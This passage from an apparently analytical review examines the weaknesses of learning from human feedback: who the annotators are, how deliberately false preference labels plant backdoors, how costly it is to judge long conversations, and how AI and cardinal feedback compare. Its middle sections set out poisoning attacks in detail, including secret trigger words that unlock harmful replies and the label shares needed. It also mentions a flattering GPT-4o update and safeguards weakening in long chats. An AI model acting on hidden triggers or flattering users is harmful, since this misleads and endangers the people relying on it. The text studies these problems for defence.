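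OpenAI announced changes to the text of the Model Spec but did not report a measured change in a deployed model. A model may not follow the Model Spec, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed, so changing the text may not change the model's behavior. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI is investing in public feedback of this kind. It would be useful to ask the same participants to rank a model's answers before and after a rule changes.

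### What developers disclose

The survey could quote the ages and nationalities of OpenAI's annotators because OpenAI had published them. Developers have since become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5. The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

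Three of the questions concern the people who produce training data: where the main sets of new human data came from; what instructions the workers received; and how the company paid them, where they lived and what protections they had. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque.

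None of the 100 questions defined in the 2025 index covers annotators' ages, ethnicities or political views, or whether the company chose annotators because they agreed with its staff. A company could therefore get a full score even if outsiders couldn't tell whose opinions its model had learned.

NVIDIA discloses more than most companies about one public dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The table shows where the largest groups of annotators lived.

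| Type of task | Three most common locations |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Programming | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Languages other than English | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

Although the workforce spanned 77 countries, 85% of the annotators for general tasks lived in three rich English-speaking countries. OpenAI's early workforce was different, which suggests that one company's annotators are a poor guide to another's.

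The paper also explains how NVIDIA handled disagreement among annotators. Three to five people scored each pair of answers from −3, if the first was much better, to 3, if the second was much better. NVIDIA averaged the three scores that were closest together and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the average of the closest three rounds to −2, which favors the first answer, and the scores of the two people who preferred the second are not counted.

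Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators, which they credit to careful recruitment and to discarding outliers. Discarding outliers makes sense when one annotator has misread some code, but much less sense for questions of taste or values, where the outliers may be the people whom broader recruitment was meant to include.

The contractor that manages the annotators may also affect the feedback. Scale AI's annotators, who worked on three of NVIDIA's four types of task, tended to give strong verdicts. The annotators for other languages came from a company called Translated and gave mild verdicts more often. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to judge more decisively, although the prompts in other languages may also have been easier.

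### Experts or a cross-section of the public

Many developers would reply that they now need experts more than representative annotators. Most of the public can't judge the long programs and advanced scientific answers that models write. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science tasks and professional experience for programming tasks. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models available to do the work.

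The reply is convincing for questions of fact. A representative sample of adults would be a poor choice to check a proof, because a majority vote fails when most voters are wrong. But the direct evidence doesn't isolate the benefit of expertise. Reward models trained on NVIDIA's data beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks, but the new dataset also had more examples and harder tasks.

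Expertise is also less useful for much of what chatbots do. General tasks made up 46% of NVIDIA's dataset, the largest share of any type. People ask chatbots about grief, religion and family quarrels. Expertise may help with parts of those answers, but it can't determine which values they should express.

Coyne recommends separating the parts of a judgment and choosing different people for each. For a question about medication, doctors could check the dose, a cross-section of patients could say whether the tone was considerate, and staff could apply the company's policy on medical advice. This would cost more than asking one person which answer is better, and some judgments are hard to divide. "Harmful" can mean that an answer will injure someone, that most people would object to it, or that the system should not be allowed to give it. A chemist can say whether instructions for making a pesticide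 would work, but has no special right to decide whether a chatbot should give them to anyone who asks.

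## Annotators who give false feedback on purpose

Choosing the right annotators only helps if they report their judgments honestly. Casper and colleagues were unsure whether preference poisoning was feasible, but they saw a weakness in letting annotators talk to the model about anything and then judge its replies, as Anthropic's early annotators did. A malicious annotator could write the questions as well as judge the replies falsely.

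### Lies, mistakes and disagreement

A single label can't show that someone is poisoning the data. Suppose three annotators all mark the same reply, which explains how to pick a lock, as the better one. The first clicked the wrong button, and the second thinks lock-picking is a harmless hobby. Only the third, who thinks the reply is dangerous and wants the model to give it anyway, is poisoning the data.

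Across many labels, careless mistakes partly cancel out, while an attacker can make every false label push in the same direction. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two using small reward models trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. When they reversed a random 5% of the labels, the smaller model's score on a safety test hardly changed (92.3 before, 92.8 after). When they reversed the 5% that mattered most for safety, the score fell to 71.8. The model's score for ordinary chat didn't fall, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage.

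### Why the chatbot was harder to corrupt

Four months after the survey, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested the attack the survey had described. The paper cites the survey, which Rando co-wrote. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and labels the more harmful reply as the better one. If the attack works, the model behaves safely until someone types the word.

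The researchers altered part of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher.

| False labels | Without the secret word | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

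About 212 false labels were enough to make the reward model usually favour the harmful reply when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations didn't fall, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. In the main experiments, the backdoor appeared in both sizes of model only when 5% of the labels were false. A rate of 3% was enough if the final stage of training made two passes over the data, or if the attacker concentrated on one topic, but a backdoor trained on one topic rarely worked on others.

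The two stages differ because the reward model learns directly from the attacker's labels, while the chatbot learns from scores for its own replies, which the attacker neither writes nor labels. The chatbot learns the backdoor only if it gives harmful replies to requests containing the secret word and those replies score highly. If it rarely gives such replies, training has little to reinforce. More false labels make the reward model favour harmful replies more strongly, and they also put the word into more of the requests used to train the chatbot.

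Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of false feedback, and they suspect this is because it already has to handle frequent disagreement between honest annotators. But they also found that when an attack succeeded, RLHF made the backdoor work on topics the attacker had never used. This did not happen when they trained models on the same data with supervised learning alone.

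They thought it would probably be impractical for an attacker to falsify 5% of the labels, but that depends on the size of the workforce. If the annotators on each project had all done equal amounts of work, 5% of the labels would have come from two of InstructGPT's 40 contractors, about six of the 115 annotators behind HH-RLHF, or about 180 of the 3,603 behind Community Alignment.

Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same requests in both stages of training. If the second stage used new requests, the chatbot might never be trained on the secret word, but they did not test this. They also had to use old conversations with other models, because collecting new feedback was too expensive.

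### Training directly on comparisons

Many developers now use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO therefore falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF. It might also seem easier to attack, because false labels reach the policy directly.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that false labels on 0.5% of the data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. To succeed with so few, the attacker must pick the most influential comparisons, which requires a copy of the model already trained on honest data. With randomly chosen comparisons, the attack needed 4–5%, about the same as an attack on ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 after the 0.5% attack and 3.43 after a 4%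 attack with random comparisons.

An ordinary annotator would not have such a copy. A public model would be an unreliable substitute, because the most influential comparisons differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential comparisons, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. DPO is therefore more vulnerable to a well-informed attacker, but these results don't show that it is more vulnerable to a typical malicious annotator.

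Even with DPO, a model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to write it. In a side experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons were false. The models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote in new conversations.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used DPO to compare 22 models. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the survey. In one test, 3% of the data consisted of comparisons altered to teach the model to mention a particular company or political subject whenever a certain phrase appeared. Across four such targets, mentions rose by an average of less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen1.5-14B. Results also varied by target, with separate attacks on the same Llama 3 model raising mentions of Tesla by 6 points and mentions of Trump by 86.

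Larger models were not reliably safer. The larger Yi model resisted the attack better than the smaller one, but in the Qwen2.5 family the larger models were mostly more vulnerable. The attack in a second test was meant to make answers worse in a particular way when the phrase appeared. It reduced helpfulness far more than honesty.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poisoned data can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Their own equation gives that conclusion little support. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen1.5-14B, it is

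log f = 154r − 7.36

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the share of poisoned data. If the logarithm is natural, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise mentions from about 0.064% of answers to 0.074%. The large effects come at higher rates. The equation is only a rough guide even there, since it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers when 3% of the data is poisoned, while the main test found a rise of 65 points.

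### How few false labels are enough

The attacker's options also matter. Rando and Tramèr simulated someone who could write the requests, and Fu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite some of the preferred answers as well. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) also studied attackers who add their own examples. The more these examples corrupted the reward model, the more they changed the language model, and every attack failed below a certain level of corruption.

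Many annotators can only choose between two answers that someone else supplies, so they can't insert a secret phrase. A malicious annotator in that position has to change the model's behaviour in general, which is much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse about 25% of the labels to make a model generally harmful, even when they chose the most influential ones. When they chose labels at random, they had to reverse about 50% for the same effect.

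Attackers with less ambitious goals need to reverse fewer labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, started from an existing attack that makes answers longer by reversing 5% of the labels. Different sets of reversed labels can produce the same reward model, so they looked for the smallest set. This reduced the number of reversals by 20–30% on HH-RLHF and by 8–13% on a dataset less than half the size, but not at all on one with under 4,000 comparisons.

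At best, the method therefore modestly reduced the share of labels the attack needed, from 5% to about 3.5%, but the attack was also weaker in that case, making answers 27% longer instead of 55%. The method assumes that the attacker can see all the labelled data and knows how the reward model represents answers, which is much more than an ordinary annotator knows.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated a minimum that no attacker of this kind can beat. They analysed DPO for a simplified model that scores each answer by adding up fixed features. Let G be the strength with which the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Reversing one label can offset at most 2β of that pull, where β is a setting of the training method, so

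number of reversed labels ≥ G / 2β

If G is 400 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 2,000 labels. The true number may be much higher, and some targets can't be reached no matter how many labels the attacker reverses.

Every honest comparison can add to G. If a developer doubles the dataset with more data of the same kind, G roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of false labels an attack needs. According to Yang and colleagues, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) has a similar result for attackers who add new examples, who also need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. These results suggest that the share of false feedback matters more than the number, so more data will protect a developer only if the share of malicious annotators doesn't grow with it.

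### Feedback from a product's users

Casper and colleagues warned that companies might save money by taking free feedback from users, some of which could be poisoned. Users can both choose the questions and rate the answers, and they don't have to pass a screening test.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The model learned invented facts, wrote less secure code and repeated false financial news. This shows that feedback can change what a model presents as true, as well as its style.

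The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that at least one large company has trained on its users' ratings. One person's ratings would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's total, and the company could filter them. The risk from false ratings is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where few other people would rate answers, or when one person controls many accounts.

### Defences and what they were tested against

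Several groups are studying preference poisoning, with new work as late as October 2026, and their experiments have shown that it is feasible. The attacks above were simulations or calculations, so they don't show how often anyone tries this on a company's training data. Defences have received less attention than attacks.

The simplest defence is to have several people judge each comparison, though three judgments cost three times as much as one. If 5% of annotators work together and three annotators chosen at random judge each comparison, the attackers will have a majority on only 0.7% of comparisons. But honest annotators often disagree, which helps an attacker. If each honest annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of three honest annotators will pick the worse answer 16% of the time. If one of the three deliberately picks the worse answer, this rises to 44%.

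Ordinary quality checks may not help, because a saboteur can correctly answer golden questions (those with known answers) and tell the same lie each time elsewhere. Rando and Tramèr suggest, but did not test, having one person write the request and another judge the replies. An attacker who inserted a secret word would then need an accomplice to reward the harmful reply.

Another approach is to look for suspicious labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three kinds of filter, developed mainly for image classifiers, on data in which 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. One looked for unusual internal activity, another for unusual effects on training, and the third for examples the model fitted badly. None reliably found the false labels. Removing the examples the model fitted *best* caught about 60% of the false labels when the attacker had chosen the most influential comparisons, but it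 worked poorly when the comparisons were chosen at random.

Developers could also limit the damage without identifying the false labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai, who had calculated the minimum number of reversals, proposed removing the most influential comparisons or giving them less weight, whether or not they looked suspicious. They say that, to their knowledge, this was the first version of DPO designed to resist deliberate attacks of this kind.

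They tested it mainly on simple models with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential labels, removing those comparisons cut the distance between the model and an honestly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target, the benefit was only about 9% greater than that of a standard penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer also has to guess the maximum number of false labels, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. At lower attack rates, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack because it also discarded useful honest data. This is a serious drawback, since the backdoor attacks above worked with 5% or less.

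Training methods designed for ordinary noise offer little protection against deliberately false feedback. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues on one Llama 2 model, the average damage score was 30.0 with standard DPO and 28.6 with a version built to tolerate wrong labels. A method that reduces overfitting lowered the score to 22.7, but most of the damage remained.

Inspecting the reward model may reveal problems that don't show up in its scores. Shi and colleagues separated a reward model's internal activity into patterns that people could interpret, such as one for harmful or discriminatory content. They used 32 safety-related patterns to rank the comparisons, then removed the comparisons that appeared least useful for teaching safety. Removing 4% of the comparisons raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more gave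 smaller gains.

This test used ordinary datasets with no deliberately false labels, so it shows that the method can remove unhelpful labels but not that it can catch an attacker. The same ranking identified the 5% of labels that did so much damage when reversed. A backdoor might be harder to find this way, because the relevant patterns may not appear until someone uses the secret word.

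## Which conversations are judged, and at what cost

Even honest, careful annotators can judge only the conversations that developers give them. Casper and colleagues note that these may not resemble the conversations people have with the finished product, and that good judgments are expensive. Both problems are worst in long conversations, which take a long time to read. They predict that this cost will tend to make RLHF less effective for long conversations.

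### How conversations reach annotators

According to the survey, the examples should ideally resemble real use but include more of the cases that a reward model gets wrong. HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's public dataset, started from real messages in two collections of chatbot conversations. Wang and colleagues then made several changes before annotators saw them:

- They removed prompts and replies that might be unsafe, including harmful or illegal content.
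- They limited the earlier part of each conversation to 2,000 words. On average it had 3.5 turns.
- They replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with text from other models, to avoid using anything ChatGPT had written.
- They asked annotators to judge only the last reply.

Replacing the earlier replies can leave a user's next message without its context. If the user wrote "make the second one shorter", the new reply above it might not contain a second one. The two collections ended in April 2023 and April 2024, so they also can't show what people ask of newer models.

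Developers can also search for difficult cases. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they compared the reward model's predictions with verified human choices. When the model was wrong, they looked for up to eight similar comparisons to label next. If it was right but gave the human choice a probability of only 75%, they looked for two.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of preference datasets with AI labels, got better results from prompts on which different models' answers had similar scores. This may not hold for human labels, because people tend to be less consistent when two answers are close in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to pair, and also uses an AI judge to reduce costs. Research on choosing examples is active but mostly measures benchmark scores, which don't show whether the examples resemble real use.

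### What a budget buys

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $18 an hour. Each judgment cost about 17 cents, which pays for at most 33 seconds of work.

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and pays the same wage, but wants more careful work. Comparing two single replies takes two minutes, while comparing two 20-turn conversations takes 40 minutes because there is 20 times as much to read. The table shows what the money buys if one person judges each comparison.

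| Share of comparisons that are long | Single-turn comparisons | 20-turn comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,667 | 0 |
| 1% | 13,866 | 140 |
| 10% | 5,172 | 575 |
| All | 0 | 833 |

If a tenth of real conversations were long, the developer would have to give up about two-thirds of its comparisons to match that share. Each long comparison would also be harder to learn from, since a single verdict doesn't show which of the 20 replies led to it.

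A cheaper compromise is to show people one long conversation and ask them to compare two versions of its final reply. This roughly halves the reading, but it can't show how an early reply affects the rest of the conversation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or pairs that differ only in the final turn. They attribute this to the prohibitive cost of having people compare whole conversations, which is the first half of the survey's argument.

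### Do models get worse in longer conversations?

The other half of the argument is that models trained on such data will do worse in long conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that performance falls, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that some of the snowballs melt.

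Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the task was split across several messages than when it came in one. When all the pieces came in a single message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Models could still do the split tasks fairly well on a good attempt, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

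These results come from models released up to early 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers split tasks into fewer pieces for two of the models, both became much less reliable in conversations of only two turns, so the results don't show a gradual decline with length. The experiment mainly tests whether a model can put together a request that arrives in parts.

Laban and colleagues identify four causes: models answer too early, rely on their own earlier mistakes, neglect the middle of the conversation and write too much. Repeating all the pieces at the end raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation, so its earlier attempts seem to have lowered its score. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the problem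 to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report a method that substantially reduces the drop in performance.

Human feedback could still cause some of these habits. An annotator who doesn't see how the conversation continues may rate a complete answer above a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better conversation. But neither study compared models trained with different amounts of feedback on conversations.

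The price of human labels may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training relied heavily on cheap automatic checks, lost about as much performance as the other models. Cheap feedback may not help unless developers also collect it on tasks that take several turns.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Safety training can also become less reliable as conversations get longer. OpenAI discussed the problem in August 2025, when it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A spokesperson quoted by DW said that safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In an OpenAI example quoted by Information Age, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

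This is credible evidence of the effect, since the company had little reason to exaggerate it. But the quoted statements don't say how often safeguards failed or why they weakened.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65–80%. The updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

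OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a later update increased safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the 50% is a relative increase, at most two-thirds of responses in the suicide and self-harm tests were safe before the update. The tests deliberately used difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use was probably higher. OpenAI changed its policies and training with advice from mental health experts, but it doesn't say whether anyone compared whole conversations to produce training data.

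### Testing the survey's explanation

The closest thing to a test of the survey's explanation is the experiment by Li and colleagues, which changed what a reward model learned from. Its method avoids human labels:

1. Take the opening of an existing conversation.
2. Have Gemini 1.5 Pro play both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns.
3. Generate a second continuation, but secretly alter the user's instruction at each turn so that the assistant's reply is worse.
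4. Label the first conversation as the better one.

The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary comparisons. They then used reward models trained with and without the new pairs to choose a chatbot's replies over three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations chosen by the models trained with the new pairs, by a margin that generally grew when there were more replies to choose from.

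This supports the idea that a lack of data on conversations weakens reward models. But three turns is not a long conversation, no person judged the results, and the same model created the examples and graded the outcome. The experiment also didn't test whether 31,000 extra single-turn pairs would have helped as much.

The evidence therefore supports the survey's predicted effect better than its explanation of that effect. A direct test would give several teams the same budget, have each spend a different share of it on long conversations, and compare the models they trained. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Human feedback on whole conversations is still scarce in 2026, though the small browser-extension study of delayed ratings is one example.

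### AI labels from written principles

Developers have mostly responded to the cost of human labels by buying fewer of them. One substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model applies written principles or scoring instructions.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained models directly on labels from either GPT-4o or people, using HH-RLHF and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's outputs with those of the model they had started from. On the summaries, the model trained on AI labels won 59.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels won 60.2%. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 49.2% and 55.7%, so the AI labels brought no measurable improvement.

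*Skywork-Reward-V2* also found a large difference. Its reward model's score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone filtered the training data, and by 2.3 when people did. Showing the AI judges similar examples with human labels improved their filtering by 0.9 points, so even a fairly small set of human labels can improve AI feedback. However, the people could use search engines and chatbots, so the comparison is partly between an AI and a person with AI help.

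The instructions developers give an AI labeler matter too. He et al. had one Llama model label the same answers under six sets of instructions, then trained a model on each set of labels. The table shows four of the resulting benchmark averages.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 |
| Compare two answers | 41.47 |
| Compare two answers, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

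The choice of instructions accounted for up to a third of the improvement. The detailed guidelines did worst, which is surprising because guidelines and notes had seemed to help the human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. One possible reason is that these guidelines, which a language model wrote, left out things that mattered. AI judges also grade several of the benchmarks, so part of the difference may reflect their preferences.

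Written principles are central to Anthropic's current practice. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. It replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations may help in situations that no rule anticipated, but they also leave more to the interpretation of the model applying them.

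### Automatic checks

A program can check a model's answer to a math problem against a known solution, or run the model's code on a set of tests. A confident tone doesn't affect the result of either check.

Automatic checks and human preferences can measure different things. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on human judgments of code. On a benchmark where the better program was the one that worked, the model chose correctly 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest this is because they told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A developer who wants code that other people can maintain needs both kinds of feedback.

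People still have to write the tests and decide what counts as a solution. If the tests are too easy, a model can learn to pass them without improving, as in the earlier experiment on misleading programs. Some work has no obvious test. A program can count the words in a story but can't establish whether it is engaging.

Some conversations can be judged by checking whether the result is correct. Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each, whereas one comparison of two long conversations costs $12 in the budget above. A developer could use such conversations for training as well as testing. But the training would reward only correct results, not patience with a confused user, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

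### Sending only some comparisons to people

A third approach is to use AI labels for most comparisons and ask people about the rest. Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which mix of human and AI labels would produce the best reward model. Xu and colleagues instead looked for the AI labels that were most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same comparisons.
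3. If its scores strongly contradict a label, the system reverses the label automatically. People judge some of the other comparisons where the scores give the label little support.
4. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the AI labels it most strongly agrees with, and the process repeats.

The table shows how often the final models beat the starting model.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
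|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people judging a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people judging a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which conversations people judged was clearly helpful on HH-RLHF. The selected mix of labels beat human labels alone, perhaps because the method also removed doubtful labels. The experiment used labels from existing datasets, so it doesn't show how well the method works with newly hired annotators.

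The method also misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. The reward model will learn these mistakes, so its scores will match GPT-4o's labels, and the comparisons will look reliable and won't be sent to a person. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

### Has the cost gone away or moved?

There is a good case that these methods solve much of the problem. A team can spend months thinking through a set of principles and then apply it to millions of comparisons, so the time spent per label is very small. Outsiders can read and criticise published principles, which they can't do with the private impressions of thousands of annotators. Where a reliable check exists, as in much of mathematics, it is cheaper and more accurate than a person.

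The objection is that a small group of people now makes the judgments that matter. A badly written principle or a missing test affects every label that depends on it, whereas one careless annotator spoils only a few. Developers also need human judgments to discover such mistakes. When Xu and colleagues ran their method without human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. With human labels, it reached 87.7%.

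The case that developers haven't solved the survey's tradeoff is stronger for open-ended conversations, where nobody can write a complete test. Developers have avoided the tradeoff there more than they have solved it, because they pay for fewer judgments but haven't made a careful human judgment of a long conversation much cheaper.

Developers could still use the savings from AI labeling to buy more human judgments of long conversations. In the $10,000 budget, having people judge only 6% of the 16,667 short comparisons would cost $600. If AI labeled the rest, and ignoring the cost of those labels, the remaining $9,400 would pay for 783 human comparisons of 20-turn conversations. No developer appears to have reported doing this.

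## Comparisons, ratings, corrections and written comments

Developers also pay for the time annotators spend giving feedback after they have read a conversation. Annotators can click on the better answer or explain what is wrong with both. Casper and colleagues call the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback fundamental, because richer annotations take more effort. But reading and checking often take up most of an annotator's time, so one more question about the same answer may add little to the cost.

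| Feedback | What the learner gets | What the annotator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which answer is better, but not by how much | Read two answers and choose |
| Rating | How good one answer is, on a scale | Read one answer and decide what each number means |
| Approval label | Whether an answer is good enough | Read one answer and click |
| Category label | Which of the developer's categories fits | Choose from a list |
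| Marked passages | Where the faults are and of what kind | Check the answer piece by piece |
| Correction | A better version of the same answer | Rewrite it, which takes skill |
| Written comment | What is wrong and perhaps why | Write a few sentences, which the learner must interpret |

### What comparisons leave out

The survey gives an example of how comparisons can mislead. Output A is always worth 1, and annotators always see this. Output B is worth 10, but annotators recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing.

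share of comparisons that A wins = 60%

average rating of A = 1

average rating of B = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, so the usual reward model would score A about 0.4 points higher. More comparisons would only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong order. The average ratings put B first, although B's average of 4 is well below its true value.

This works only if the distances between points on the scale are meaningful. Suppose annotators use a five-point scale instead, and give B a 5 when they recognise its value and a 1 when they don't. B then averages 2.6, so if they consider A middling and give it a 3, A wins again. Feedback is *cardinal* if the distances between scores are meaningful, and *ordinal* if it gives only an order. Casper and colleagues doubted that people could provide good cardinal feedback, because choosing a number takes more thought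 than choosing an answer, and annotators agree with one another less when they choose numbers.

### Why comparisons can't always identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need cardinal feedback anyway. Slocum also co-wrote the survey, which the paper cites. Their proof uses two models and two prompts:

1. The models give the same answers to every prompt except two. The first model does better on a medical question, say, and the second on a request for a poem.
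2. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. They therefore prefer different models.
3. Because they agree about every pair of answers, they would supply identical comparisons, however many they made.
4. An algorithm that learns only from those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

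The proof is sound, but it covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which don't show how important one prompt is relative to another. Numbers are one way to supply that information. Another is to ask each developer, "Would you rather fix the medical answer or the poem?" Their replies would differ, and neither would have to give a number.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose an answer is a poor guide to importance, in response to the possible defense that reward models in ordinary RLHF already infer the strength of a preference from this frequency. Nearly everyone will reject both an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, so the two faults will look equally serious. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, which gives no frequency.

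### Putting a price on a better answer

To measure importance, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They put a low value (0.13) on getting the better of two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family" and a high value (6.34) on getting a proper answer about data structures instead of "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error.

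The researchers then changed direct preference optimisation (DPO) so that the gap between two answers' scores had to match the labeler's amount. On new pairs, this version predicted the amounts with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. They take this as evidence that the amounts carry real information, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because only the modified version had trained on the amounts. Even if the amounts were pure noise, a model that always guessed their average would have half the squared error of one whose guesses varied as much as the amounts did.

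Three training experiments are more informative. In the first, labelers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two whole models they preferred. The cardinal method picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the result may overstate the method's advantage. In the second, an existing reward model supplied the labels, without the noise that people would add, and the cardinal method achieved a 50% higher average reward.

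The third experiment used the labelers' own judgments. The table shows how often each trained model ranked two answers as the labeler had.

| Pairs | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, because the cardinal version was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate where more was at stake. But guessing would score 50%, so neither model had learned much. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the overall scores were 50% and 65%, and with a stronger one both were 34%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

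There were also few labelers, with only one judging each pair in the training data, and they never paid the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different, but that research concerned goods people might want for themselves, and a labeler has no use for the answer to a stranger's medical question. Some of the amounts weren't in money, because the researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement and kept both kinds.

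### How much the extra information costs

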